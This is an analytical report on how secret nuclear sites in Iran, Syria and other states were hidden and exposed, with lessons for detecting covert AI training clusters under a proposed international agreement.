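A reporter at the White House briefing asked why the agencies had let Iran nearly finish Fordow before disclosing it. An official answered that the tunnels could at first have had several uses, so the agencies waited until the construction could only be for centrifuges. A British official quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* said it was "like a stake-out of a building", where the police know something is wrong but need the evidence.

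The American officials also said they had learned that such accusations need a very credible presentation. They presumably had Iraq's aluminium tubes in mind.

Diplomacy was another reason to wait. The Obama administration planned to confront Iran with the evidence later in 2009, according to Fox News' *U.S. officials found clues revealing Iran nuclear site*. Protecting informants may also have been a reason. If Akbari was the source, an early announcement could have exposed him while he was still advising Iranian officials.

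Iran built slowly enough that the agencies could watch until they were sure and still disclose the site before it began operating. Seven years after the first digging, Iran had installed no centrifuges, and it planned to start the plant in 2011.

An agency watching a suspected AI cluster would have much less time to wait, because under the strictest proposed threshold a forbidden training run could be over in a month. Under the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose, the agency would not have to prove what the cluster was for once the chips had arrived. Before then, the purpose of an empty hall with a large power supply would be as unclear as that of a tunnel.

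### Iran's letter and its legal argument

On Monday 21 September 2009, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it had decided to build a new pilot plant to enrich uranium to up to 5 percent. The letter gave almost no other details. The IAEA told the Americans, who had been preparing a joint presentation about the plant with Britain and France since the summer and now hurried to deliver it. President Obama told the Russian president on Wednesday, intelligence officers from the three countries briefed the IAEA in Vienna on Thursday, and Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown announced the plant's existence in Pittsburgh on Friday.

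American officials said Iran had written because it had learned the secret was out. That is plausible, but the intelligence agencies were less sure. In the government's prepared answers, they drafted "We do not know" as the reply to the question of why Iran had revealed the plant.

Iran claimed that it had broken no rule. Code 3.1, part of the detailed arrangements that states with safeguards agreements make with the IAEA, sets the deadline for giving the agency the design of a new plant. The old version set the deadline at 180 days before nuclear material arrived, while the revised version requires a state to report as soon as it decides to build. Iran accepted the revised version in 2003, after the exposure of Natanz, and announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one.

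Iran told the IAEA that its atomic energy organisation received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 and started building the plant then. If those dates are right and the old rule applied, Iran's letter of September 2009 was more than a year early.

The IAEA replied that a state cannot change the arrangement on its own, so the revised rule still applied and Iran was late even if its dates were true. The United States added that Iran had begun the plant before March 2007, a period when the rule's application was not in dispute. U.S. officials refused to give specific evidence for this, and Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) reported doubts about it. The satellite images could not settle the argument because they showed digging before 2007 but not when Iran decided to put centrifuges in the tunnels.

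An AI agreement would also have to set the date when the duty to declare a site begins. If that duty began only when chips arrived, a state could lawfully build the hall, power supply and cooling in secret, and be a few weeks from training by the time it had to tell anyone.

### What inspectors found

Iran let IAEA inspectors into Fordow on 26 October 2009, five weeks after its letter. They went through every area of the plant, took photographs and collected environmental samples. The plant had room for 16 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, with about 3,000 machines in total. Iran had installed the mounting pads, pipes and cables but had not connected them, and a separate building held transformers and water chillers. Iran said that no nuclear material had entered the plant.

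The design matched the detailed information that several governments had given the IAEA, so this time the intelligence was right. Inspectors could confirm it within weeks because Iran let them in.

The best public evidence of Fordow's purpose was its size. Iran had designed Natanz for 54,000 centrifuges so that it could regularly refuel one power reactor. Fordow had room for only about 3,000, which made little sense for producing electricity. American intelligence estimated that it could make roughly one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium a year. Iran said it wanted a backup in case someone bombed Natanz, but Fordow could have replaced only a small part of Natanz's capacity.

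In one of the plant's two halls, inspectors also saw the Iranians tearing out the cascade pipes and cutting more rock for the area where uranium enters the machines. The IAEA did not make this public at the time. The Iranians said that they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger equipment. According to *Summary of Report*, by Albright, Pabian and Stricker, several inspectors, including centrifuge experts, did not believe this. Highly enriched uranium has to be handled in small containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction, so a hall built for it needs a smaller feed area than a hall for low enrichment. The inspectors suspected that Iran was hurriedly converting a hall built for weapons-grade uranium into one for low enrichment. Albright, Pabian and Stricker find this the most convincing explanation, but they acknowledge that some evidence contradicts it and that not everyone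 accepts it.

If the suspicion is right, Fordow would have started from uranium already enriched to about 3 percent, and Iran's stock of that was at Natanz under IAEA surveillance. To run Fordow in secret, Iran would have had to take uranium from the monitored stock and risk detection, or make more at another hidden plant. A secret AI cluster would depend on a monitored supply only if governments were tracking the chips.

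### The archive taken in 2018

In early 2018 Israel seized Iranian documents now known as the nuclear archive. They cover the Amad Plan, a programme of the early 2000s to make five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. They include a photograph of support buildings under construction for a project called Al Ghadir. Albright and colleagues compared the photograph with satellite images and identified the site as Fordow, photographed in 2004 or earlier. Albright and Pabian (2018) had pointed out in *Qom Site Layout* that a schematic of the tunnels also matches the entrances at Fordow.

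According to their analysis, Iran began building the plant as early as 2002 to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year. A draft order in the archive would have made the defence ministry, instead of the atomic energy organisation, responsible for enriching uranium from 3 percent to over 90 percent. Starting with 3 percent enriched uranium instead of natural uranium would have roughly tripled the plant's output of weapons-grade uranium.

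If the documents are genuine, Iran's 2009 claim that the plant began in 2007 as a civilian project was false. Israel had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Iran still says it designed the plant only for low enrichment. The commercial images that the IAEA obtained in 2009 support the archive on one point, because they show construction from 2002. The documents don't cover what happened to the plant after 2003, when Iran reorganised the weapons programme. American intelligence judged in 2009 that Iran had halted that programme in 2003, but Albright and colleagues think Iran scaled it down and kept the plant's weapons-grade design.

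Western agencies had identified Fordow without learning how it began, and they had missed another site altogether. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues (2019) found documents in the archive on a former plant, previously unknown to outsiders, that was probably meant to make uranium metal parts for warheads. Iran had already abandoned the plant, so satellites and inspectors had little chance of finding it later. It was discovered only because Israel obtained the archive, and other finished projects may have left no such records.

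### Hiding a site and hardening it

Iran told the IAEA in October 2009 that it had chosen Fordow as a protected site because of threats to bomb Natanz. The United States said Iran had built the plant to be secret. Both explanations may be true, but the two aims conflict. Digging deep into a mountain takes years and is visible from above, and a base with elite guards attracts attention. Iraq's site at Tarmiya, by contrast, went unrecognised but had no protection once the bombing started.

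Fordow's location inside a mountain was useful to Iran even though it did not keep the plant secret. By November 2012 Iran had filled the plant with 2,784 centrifuges, and 696 of them were enriching uranium to 20 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities*. Iran stopped enriching there under the nuclear deal of 2015, but the negotiators could not persuade it to close the plant. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, said in 2009 that bombing Iran's nuclear sites would delay the programme by only one to three years. So the plant was publicly known for nearly 16 years before anyone attacked it.

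A buried AI cluster would be harder to protect than a plant like Fordow. A large one needs far more electricity and must get rid of all that energy as heat, so an attacker could stop it by destroying the substation or the cooling equipment on the surface. But it would need protection for much less time. A state that kept a discovered cluster running for a few more months could finish its model, so it might care more about surviving an attack than about staying hidden.

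### The strikes and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA report showing Iranian noncompliance preempted Israeli attack*. The same day, Iran notified the agency of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and the visit never took place. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan and using its heaviest bunker-penetrating bombs on Fordow.

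The bombing ended most of the inspections. Iran has since denied the IAEA access to virtually all its declared facilities except the nuclear power station at Bushehr, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In September the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had had virtually no access for six months (Israel National News, *IAEA*, 2026). That period began in the early weeks of the war, which suggests that the war ended whatever limited visits had continued after the first one.

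The main uncertainty is Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium. The IAEA's estimate dates from 13 June 2025, and EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported in October that the agency cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location. Grossi said in July that he believed the material was still at the nuclear sites, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), but he has no inspectors there to confirm it. In November he told the board that the agency had lost its continuous record of the stock at the bombed sites about 18 months earlier, and that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted nothing (Mehr News Agency's *غروسي يتخذ موقفًا ضد إيران من جديد*).

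Inspectors have thus lost track even of declared material, which safeguards normally check well. Checking it requires regular visits, which a bombed state can easily refuse. Iran has refused them, saying that the United States keeps threatening new attacks. It also objects to an American reward of up to 20 million dollars for information on its nuclear programme, according to news.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab*, and argues that nobody can demand inspections while its staff face killings and sabotage. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Grossi has since proposed restoring access in small technical steps, beginning with talks and a report on the sites that escaped the bombing, but Iran has rejected the proposal.

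A government that bombed a secret AI cluster would be just as unsure whether anyone had copied the model out first.

The Isfahan plant is the newest and least understood of Iran's known enrichment sites. Diplomats suspect that it lies in a tunnel network that the 2025 strikes targeted, where Iran also stores uranium enriched to 60 percent. Satellite images show vehicles moving near the tunnels, but not what they carried or whether the plant contains any nuclear material. In 2009 inspectors were inside Fordow five weeks after Iran's letter, but by November 2026, 17 months after Iran declared the Isfahan plant, the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was.

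## Syria: the reactor at al-Kibar

Syria built its secret reactor in a plain building in the eastern desert, near the Euphrates and the town of al-Kibar, rather than inside a mountain as Iran did at Fordow. Israeli aircraft destroyed it early on 6 September 2007, when it was nearly finished. Syria belonged to the NPT and had a safeguards agreement, but it had never told the IAEA about the reactor. Syria denied that the building had been nuclear, and Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018. For years the fullest public account was therefore the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), in which intelligence officials showed reporters their evidence.

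The reactor resembled one at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre. Its fuel was natural uranium metal, so Syria needed no centrifuges to make it. In this design, graphite blocks slow the neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction in unenriched fuel, and carbon dioxide carries away the heat. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the core had an estimated 843 fuel channels and may have been able to produce 25 megawatts of heat or more. A reactor of this kind makes nearly a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so 300 days of operation at 25 megawatts would yield about 7 kilograms, slightly less than a significant quantity. The site had no equipment for generating electricity, and American officials thought the reactor less suited to research than facilities Syria already had.

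### Why satellites did not explain the building

Construction probably began in 2001. At first the reactor hall had much the same profile as the one at Yongbyon. The Syrians then added thin outer walls and a light false roof, which changed its outline. Much of the building was below ground, and an earth bank blocked the view from the bottom of the canyon.

Cooling equipment often reveals a reactor. At al-Kibar, pipes ran from the river up the canyon to an underground tank, and a separate pipe would have returned the warm water. The river could easily have absorbed the reactor's 25 megawatts of heat, less than a fifth of the heat from a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The site's high-voltage power equipment was also underground. The lack of visible air defences made the building look less important in images, but left it as exposed to bombing as Iraq's plant at Tarmiya.

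American agencies first noticed the building in 2005 or 2006, several years after work began. They searched older satellite photographs for earlier stages of construction, but the only sharp ones showed a building already complete on the outside. Presumably nobody had had a reason to photograph that stretch of desert in detail any earlier. The finished building had no massive power supply, ventilation or cooling system that analysts could see, so the agencies found it hard to work out what it was for.

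### The photographs from inside

The agencies had found the building by investigating contacts between North Korean and Syrian officials. Information they received in 2001 clarified older reports, and together these suggested that North Korean nuclear officials had been dealing with senior Syrians since about 1997. By 2003 the agencies judged that the dealings were probably nuclear, but they did not know what the project was or where it was. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region, searched satellite images of the area, and found the unexplained building.

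In the spring of 2007 the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken with a handheld camera inside and outside the building over a period of time. American officials refused to say who had obtained them. Published accounts credit Israeli intelligence but disagree about how it got them. Der Spiegel reported in 2009 that Israeli agents had broken into a Syrian official's laptop at a London hotel in late 2006. David Makovsky wrote in The New Yorker in 2012 that they had raided the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, in March 2007. Makovsky's date fits the American account better.

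Analysts first had to establish that the photographs showed the same building as the satellite images. The windows, doors and holes in the walls all matched. In one case, analysts traced a ventilation duct from a crawl space inside the building to a window, then found it coming out of the same window in an image taken from above.

The officials then compared the interior with that of the Yongbyon reactor. The tops of the two reactor vessels had similar arrangements of openings for control rods and refuelling tubes. Other photographs showed the vessel's steel lining, covered in small pipes for cooling water, before and after the builders installed it. The officials said that only North Korea had built a reactor of this type in the previous 35 years.

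A reporter objected that the design came from Calder Hall, a British reactor of the 1950s, and had been public for decades, so Syria might have copied it without North Korean help. The officials had other evidence of North Korean involvement. Senior staff from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began, and in 2002 North Koreans were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria. An undated photograph showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. It proved only that the North Korean had been in Syria, but it would be an odd coincidence if the two men had met about something else.

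American officials gave no figure for the workforce. Syria later told the IAEA that the building could not have been nuclear, partly because the country had too few qualified people. Syria may have had that shortage, but North Korea could supply the missing expertise, and a project with one main building and an imported design needs few people who understand its purpose. The reactor's purpose stayed hidden for about six years, until photographs from inside settled the question, because few people could have given it away and little could be learned from looking at the building.

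Similar photographs of a secret AI cluster would show racks of servers, and perhaps which chips they contained, but no distinctive design like the one that matched Syria's reactor to Yongbyon. The first lead might also be harder to get. The agencies noticed Syria's project because foreign specialists kept visiting, and a great power that could build a datacenter with its own engineers wouldn't need such visitors.

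### How sure the officials were

The officials said they had told President Bush that the building was a reactor, that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work, that the two countries were cooperating on this reactor, and that it was meant to supply a nuclear weapons programme. They had high confidence in the first two claims but only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping at the site itself. That confidence rose after the strike, partly because a high-level North Korean delegation soon arrived and met officials from the secret programme.

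US intelligence officials believed the reactor was for weapons because they could think of no other reason for Syria to take on the expense and risk. But they had low confidence in that judgement because they had little direct evidence. They knew of no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar, which Syria would have needed to extract the plutonium, and they had found no work on warheads. One official said they separated evidence from judgement because of lessons from earlier experience, presumably the mistakes over Iraq in 2002.

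Reporters also asked where Syria would have got uranium for the fuel. The officials had nothing they could share, but Syria turned out to have the fuel.

### The strike

In early August 2007 the Syrians finished the outside of the pump house and the pipeline. After that, satellites could not have shown any remaining step before the reactor started. The officials thought testing would probably take weeks or months more, but they had to assume that Syria could start the reactor at any time.

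Syria would have had to run the reactor for months before it could get plutonium from the fuel. But bombing a running reactor could scatter radioactive material beside the Euphrates, so anyone who wanted to bomb it had to act before it started. The American government considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to get the reactor dismantled or permanently disabled. Israel regarded the reactor as a threat to its existence and attacked. The officials said Israel neither asked for nor received American approval.

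The IAEA received the American information only in 2008. In its 2011 report, the agency regretted that governments had not shared the information sooner and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts. If Syria had allowed an inspection in the summer of 2007, inspectors would have found the reactor intact. But Syria would have learned from a request for access that its secret was out, and it could have refused and continued the project.

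### Demolition and dust

Soon after the raid the Syrians began removing equipment, often at night or under tarpaulins. On 10 October they blew up what was left of the building. By the end of the month they had buried the remains, and later put up a light metal building on top. The demolition briefly exposed the parts made of heavy reinforced concrete, which let the Americans confirm that the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers were where the photographs had indicated.

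Neither Syria nor Israel explained the raid at the time, and the story came out mainly through leaks from American and Israeli officials, according to the NTI. The Institute for Science and International Security published satellite photographs in October 2007 and cautiously supported the idea that the target was a reactor. Other experts doubted it.

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought this unlikely because of the particles' shape and distribution. The graphite and steel were weaker evidence, since the graphite particles were too small to test for reactor-grade purity and the steel had other uses.

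Syria said the building had been a missile facility and that the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 kilometres away. Before the raid, however, the pumps were not connected to the treatment plant, and a pipe ran from the building back to the river, downstream of the intake. After the raid, Syria removed parts of that return pipe and laid a new pipe to the treatment plant. It also claimed that the area had too little electricity for a reactor, but inspectors saw all the river pumps running.

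Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. After the raid, the commission stopped the deliveries with part of the order still uncollected. This did not prove that the barite was for al-Kibar, and the IAEA said only that it could not rule out a nuclear use.

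After June 2008 Syria refused further access to the site, the debris and three other locations that governments had linked to the reactor. It argued that its safeguards agreement did not cover these places because they were military. The IAEA replied that the agreement contains no such exemption, but never used its power to demand a special inspection.

In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It noted that absolute proof is impossible in safeguards and that it must draw reasonable inferences from all the available information. It could not say what the three other locations were for. The following month its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

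### What inspectors found after 2024

In March 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power, Syria and the IAEA agreed to reopen the case. Inspectors had sampled all three locations by October, and Assad fell in December. The IAEA reported in September 2025 that samples from one location contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards making fuel. The particles had survived for at least 17 years after the raid, which shows how strong this kind of evidence is once inspectors can get in. The new authorities said they had no information that could explain the particles.

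The main discovery came from a site that Syria's new government disclosed to the IAEA in a letter of 17 July 2026, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. The site was probably the one that Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026) calls "Site 99", where Israeli officials said the Assad government had stored material from the reactor project. The United States had helped to arrange the deal over the site. Israel had been watching Site 99 closely for about two years, so Israel may have found the store before the IAEA heard of it.

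When inspectors arrived in August, they had to break through walls and squeeze along narrow passages to reach the uranium, according to Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste (Zappei 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria had roughly one full load.

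The IAEA now knows that Syria made the fuel itself, in an undeclared plant. Inspectors also visited a planned reprocessing site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). In 2008, American officials had been unable to publicly account for the fuel and had known of no reprocessing plant near the reactor. Syria had hidden the supporting sites better than the reactor, and they outlasted it by almost two decades.

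At al-Kibar, excavation has uncovered cooling infrastructure consistent with a reactor. News reports differ slightly on how firmly the IAEA's confidential report of 1 September 2026 states its conclusion. The Straits Times' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* repeats the phrase "very likely", while Zappei quotes the report as listing a "nuclear reactor under construction" among the things Syria had failed to declare. Both accounts leave little doubt that Syria was building a reactor. Grossi said it was almost complete and of a type that could quickly produce material for weapons, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). The IAEA can match pipes and uranium to a reactor design, but only documents or witnesses could show whether Assad had decided to build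 a bomb.

On 9 September 2026 the board ended the investigation by consensus and declared that Syria was no longer in breach. The uranium is under IAEA surveillance and will stay in Syria. North Korea's role remains the least settled part. Grossi said he currently had no mandate to investigate it further (Zappei and Colborne 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). The Institute for Science and International Security said the new findings did not explain the North Korean cooperation or the full extent of the reactor and reprocessing project.

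## How long secret nuclear programmes stayed hidden, counted across cases

Iraq, Iran and Syria's efforts to hide nuclear sites are unusually well documented, but three cases can't show how often hiding works. That requires counting all known attempts, of which there have been few.

Baker uses a list from Harvard's Belfer Center of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None acquired a bomb while it was a member.

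Routine inspections rarely exposed these programmes. All seven states had the older kind of safeguards agreement, and in six of them the IAEA did not notice the weapons work while it was going on. The exception was North Korea, where the agency's first inspections in the early 1990s showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. But North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In the other six cases, before the state had a weapon, it gave up or outsiders discovered the programme by means other than routine inspections.

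The older agreements had this gap from the start. Until the late 1980s, governments generally assumed that a cheating state would have to divert material from inspected plants, and that national intelligence services would catch any state that built a separate secret supply, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies*. Baker adds that negotiators thought most states could not build such a supply on their own. He knows of no state that tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under these agreements, though Iraq planned to in 1990 and ran out of time.

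Baker finds no known case of a state building a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant under the stricter inspection system of the Additional Protocol. But that system has hardly been tested, since Baker finds only one state, Iran, that pursued weapons while applying a Protocol. In Iran, inspectors took samples at three suspected sites, at least some of which other governments had pointed out, and found processed uranium at all three. In May 2025 the IAEA linked the sites to an undeclared nuclear programme that had lasted until the early 2000s, so the samples revealed work that had ended more than a decade earlier.

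Even one timely detection would be weak evidence that the system works, since a system that catches half of all cheats has an even chance of catching any one of them. The shortage of attempts might mean that the Protocol deters states, or only that states with something to hide don't sign it.

Baker found much the same in arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, the nearest precedent for an AI agreement between two great powers. He counts one allegation of serious secret cheating across the three treaties with extensive inspections. The United States accused Russia of developing and testing a missile that one of the treaties banned, 26 years after that treaty took effect. Such a missile needs test flights, which foreign sensors can track, whereas a training run can take place entirely indoors.

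### Eight sites and who exposed them

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to make bomb material between 1939 and 2012. *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann) lists 253 nuclear plants and marks those that a state may have built in secret. The table below is much smaller and covers well-documented sites, so it is not a random sample. Its rows for Iraq, Iran and Syria draw on the histories above.

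| Site | Construction began | First known foreign suspicion of the site | Public exposure | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, bomb programme | 1970s | 1977 | March 1993 | Its own president |
| Argentina, Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant | 1978 | 1981, by the CIA's later account | November 1983 | Its own president |
| Iraq, Tarmiya | Late 1987 | Early 1991, purpose unknown | Mid-1991 | Inspectors, with a defector's help |
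| Iran, Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | Late 2001 | August 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
| Syria, al-Kibar reactor | 2001 | 2005 | Late 2007 | Leaks and satellite photographs after Israel bombed it |
| Iran, Fordow | 2002 | 2008 at the latest | September 2009 | American, British and French leaders, after Iran's letter |
| Syria, reactor fuel store | Unknown | About 2024 | 2026 | The government that replaced Assad's |
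| North Korea, Yongbyon enrichment hall | 2009, by its hosts' account | None on record | November 2010 | Its own government |

In four of the eight rows, the country's own government revealed the site. Inspectors exposed only Tarmiya, and they did it with powers that Iraq had to grant after losing a war, which went beyond those in an ordinary safeguards agreement.

The six sites with a reasonably clear starting date stayed out of public view for one to seven years, with a median of four to five. Most of these delays did less harm than they might have because the plants took a long time to build. Natanz, Fordow, al-Kibar and Pilcaniyeu all became public before they produced anything. An AI cluster would also take time to build, but it could finish its first forbidden training run within months of starting up.

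Argentina's secret plant at Pilcaniyeu shows how a government can notice a site without learning what it is. Argentina had refused to join the NPT, so building the plant in secret did not violate that treaty. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) quotes an account that only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. British assessments of 1979 and 1980 missed the plant, and so did American ones after the Falklands War of 1982. In 1985 the CIA wrote that it had known of the plant since 1981, although its earlier assessments had not mentioned it. A former Argentine official gave a possible explanation, saying that the American embassy's nuclear attaché had asked to visit because of satellite images, and that the Argentines had camouflaged everything and given him a sham tour.

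On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. Other governments had suspected a weapons programme for years. Bollfrass cites a 1974 West German report that named South Africa among the states able to build a bomb fairly quickly, and in 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a test site in the Kalahari Desert. But outsiders could not establish the existence or size of an arsenal until de Klerk described it. By then IAEA inspectors had spent more than a year checking South Africa's declared uranium, and the government had not told them that some of it came from bombs.

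In October 2002 the United States correctly accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, but without identifying a site. Eight years later, officials at Yongbyon showed three visiting Americans a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. One of the visitors was Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. He wrote in his trip report that his hosts said construction had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors. Foreign satellites watched Yongbyon constantly, but the North Koreans had put the centrifuges inside an existing building. Hecker doubted that they could have installed so many machines so quickly without earlier work somewhere else, so the hall was also evidence of an undisclosed site.

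A state could also put AI chips in an existing hall, but it would still have to supply power and cooling that a small centrifuge plant doesn't need.

### How accurate intelligence estimates have been

Most of the IAEA's leads on undeclared sites come from national intelligence services, so the quality of their work matters at least as much as the quality of the agency's own. Scholars who have rated the intelligence services' work disagree about how good it is.

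In *Misunderestimation* (2006, revised version published 2014), Montgomery and Mount examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly for policy reasons. Bollfrass reports nearly the opposite on the political science site Good Authority. He compared Cold War estimates by several countries and found that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while those of continental European services were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, he says, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

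Differences in sampling may explain part of the gap. Montgomery and Mount looked only at states thought to have wanted a bomb. A sample that includes quieter countries probably contains many judgements that were easy to get right, such as that a government had not yet decided to build anything. The disagreement over the direction of the errors is harder to resolve, because estimates of one country can err both ways. In 1966 American analysts wrote that India could test a nuclear device within a year of deciding to, which Bollfrass considers too fast. In 1974 they failed to warn that India was about to test one. The direction a scholar finds therefore depends partly on whether they score judgements of technical ability or of intentions.

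Neither figure measures how often the services found hidden sites, because an agency can have a good record of judging what governments want and still miss an enrichment plant. Bollfrass, for example, rates Britain's 1979 assessment of Argentina as fair because it correctly reported no sign of a weapons programme, even though its writers knew nothing about the plant at Pilcaniyeu.

Bollfrass also looked for what made estimates better or worse. Estimates contained more errors when programmes were larger, more complex or imported a lot. The effect of imports surprised him because supply chains cross borders, where others can watch them. Estimates tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter. Miller, a political scientist, concludes that a civil nuclear energy programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to come to light, while Bollfrass found that the agencies were more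 likely to misjudge countries that produced nuclear energy. These findings are compatible, because a civil programme may draw foreign attention to a country and also give analysts more to misread. A large legal AI industry would probably have both effects too.

India's 1974 test shows how promises can mislead analysts. In 1969 British intelligence told ministers to expect six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere and longer for a full underground one, although it conceded that India could prepare a demonstration quickly and in secret. No warning came before the 1974 test. British and American analysts had assumed India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, even though India said openly that it saw no conflict between the supply agreements and a "peaceful" explosion. An American review found that analysts had paid little attention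 to the few reports pointing to a test, and that each collection agency had assumed finding hard evidence was mainly someone else's job.

Bollfrass notes that treaty membership helps analysts decide where not to look. This saves effort when a state is honest but also helps a state that signs in bad faith. A government planning a covert AI site would therefore have a reason to join an AI agreement early and comply visibly at its other sites.

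### The programmes missing from every list

These counts can't include a programme that nobody discovered. The programmes of all seven states in Baker's count came to light. If one more NPT member ran a programme that remains secret, the share that came to light falls to seven in eight, or 88 percent. If three did, it falls to 70 percent. We can't work out from the known cases how many programmes remain secret, so the share they suggest is an upper bound.

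Baker gives two reasons to think that few secret nuclear programmes remain undiscovered. First, states want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, which they get only if others know about the weapons. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. Second, new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid, as Syria's have done since Baker wrote.

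The first reason doesn't cover programmes that a state abandoned halfway, and it would apply less well to AI. A state could use a secretly trained model for research, espionage or cyberattacks without telling anyone about it, and might lose much of the benefit if it did. Iran Watch, an American research project, judges that after the 2025 strikes, any further Iranian weapons work is more likely than ever to happen at secret sites. If so, a list drawn up today would leave out the most recent programmes.

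The Iranian archive that Israel seized in 2018 gave outsiders a rare chance to check what they had missed about the Amad Plan. *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure* (Albright and Burkhard, 2021) lists the programme's 20 main sites. Western intelligence and the IAEA had known nothing about nine of them. Intelligence services may have known more than they made public, and the nine may have included small or short-lived sites. Still, nearly half of the main sites had stayed hidden for some fifteen years, even though this was one of the most closely watched programmes in the world.

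The same governments had known for years that Iran had a weapons programme. A programme is easier to detect than any particular site because it has several sites, and finding one can expose the whole effort. If outsiders have a 55 percent chance of finding each site, as the Iranian figure suggests, and each discovery is independent, they have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of four. Real discoveries aren't independent, since one site can lead to the next, but a state that needs only one forbidden building still has much better odds of hiding its programme than a state that needs four.

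A colocated AI cluster is a single site, so the 55 percent figure may be a better guide than Baker's perfect record, if either applies. By this arithmetic, a run spread across many sites should be easier to catch, unless each small site is much harder to find.

### A model of hiding against finding

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) considers future proliferation rather than past cases. It models a race between technologies that help a state build a nuclear bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. AI could help the first side by advising weapons designers and the second by sifting satellite images and trade data. The model does not cover hidden datacenters.

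Each side has a score. Concealment (P) starts at 20 and detection (D) at 50, because experts broadly agree that detection is ahead today. Concealment then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, since governments tend to upgrade it only after a crisis. The chance that others detect an attempt depends on the gap between the scores:

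probability of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

Allison and Herzog assume that states worldwide start one secret weapons programme every 20 years on average, or 0.05 a year. They multiply that rate by the chance of escaping detection and sum over ten years to get R, the expected number of undetected attempts. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

They run the model with concealment technology advancing at three different speeds. They also test two variations. In one, detection gets three larger upgrades, starting in the first year. In the other, up to four times as many states attempt a secret programme once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table gives the probability of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

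| Concealment technology initially doubles every | Ordinary upgrades | Early, large upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more states try | Early, large upgrades, more states try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

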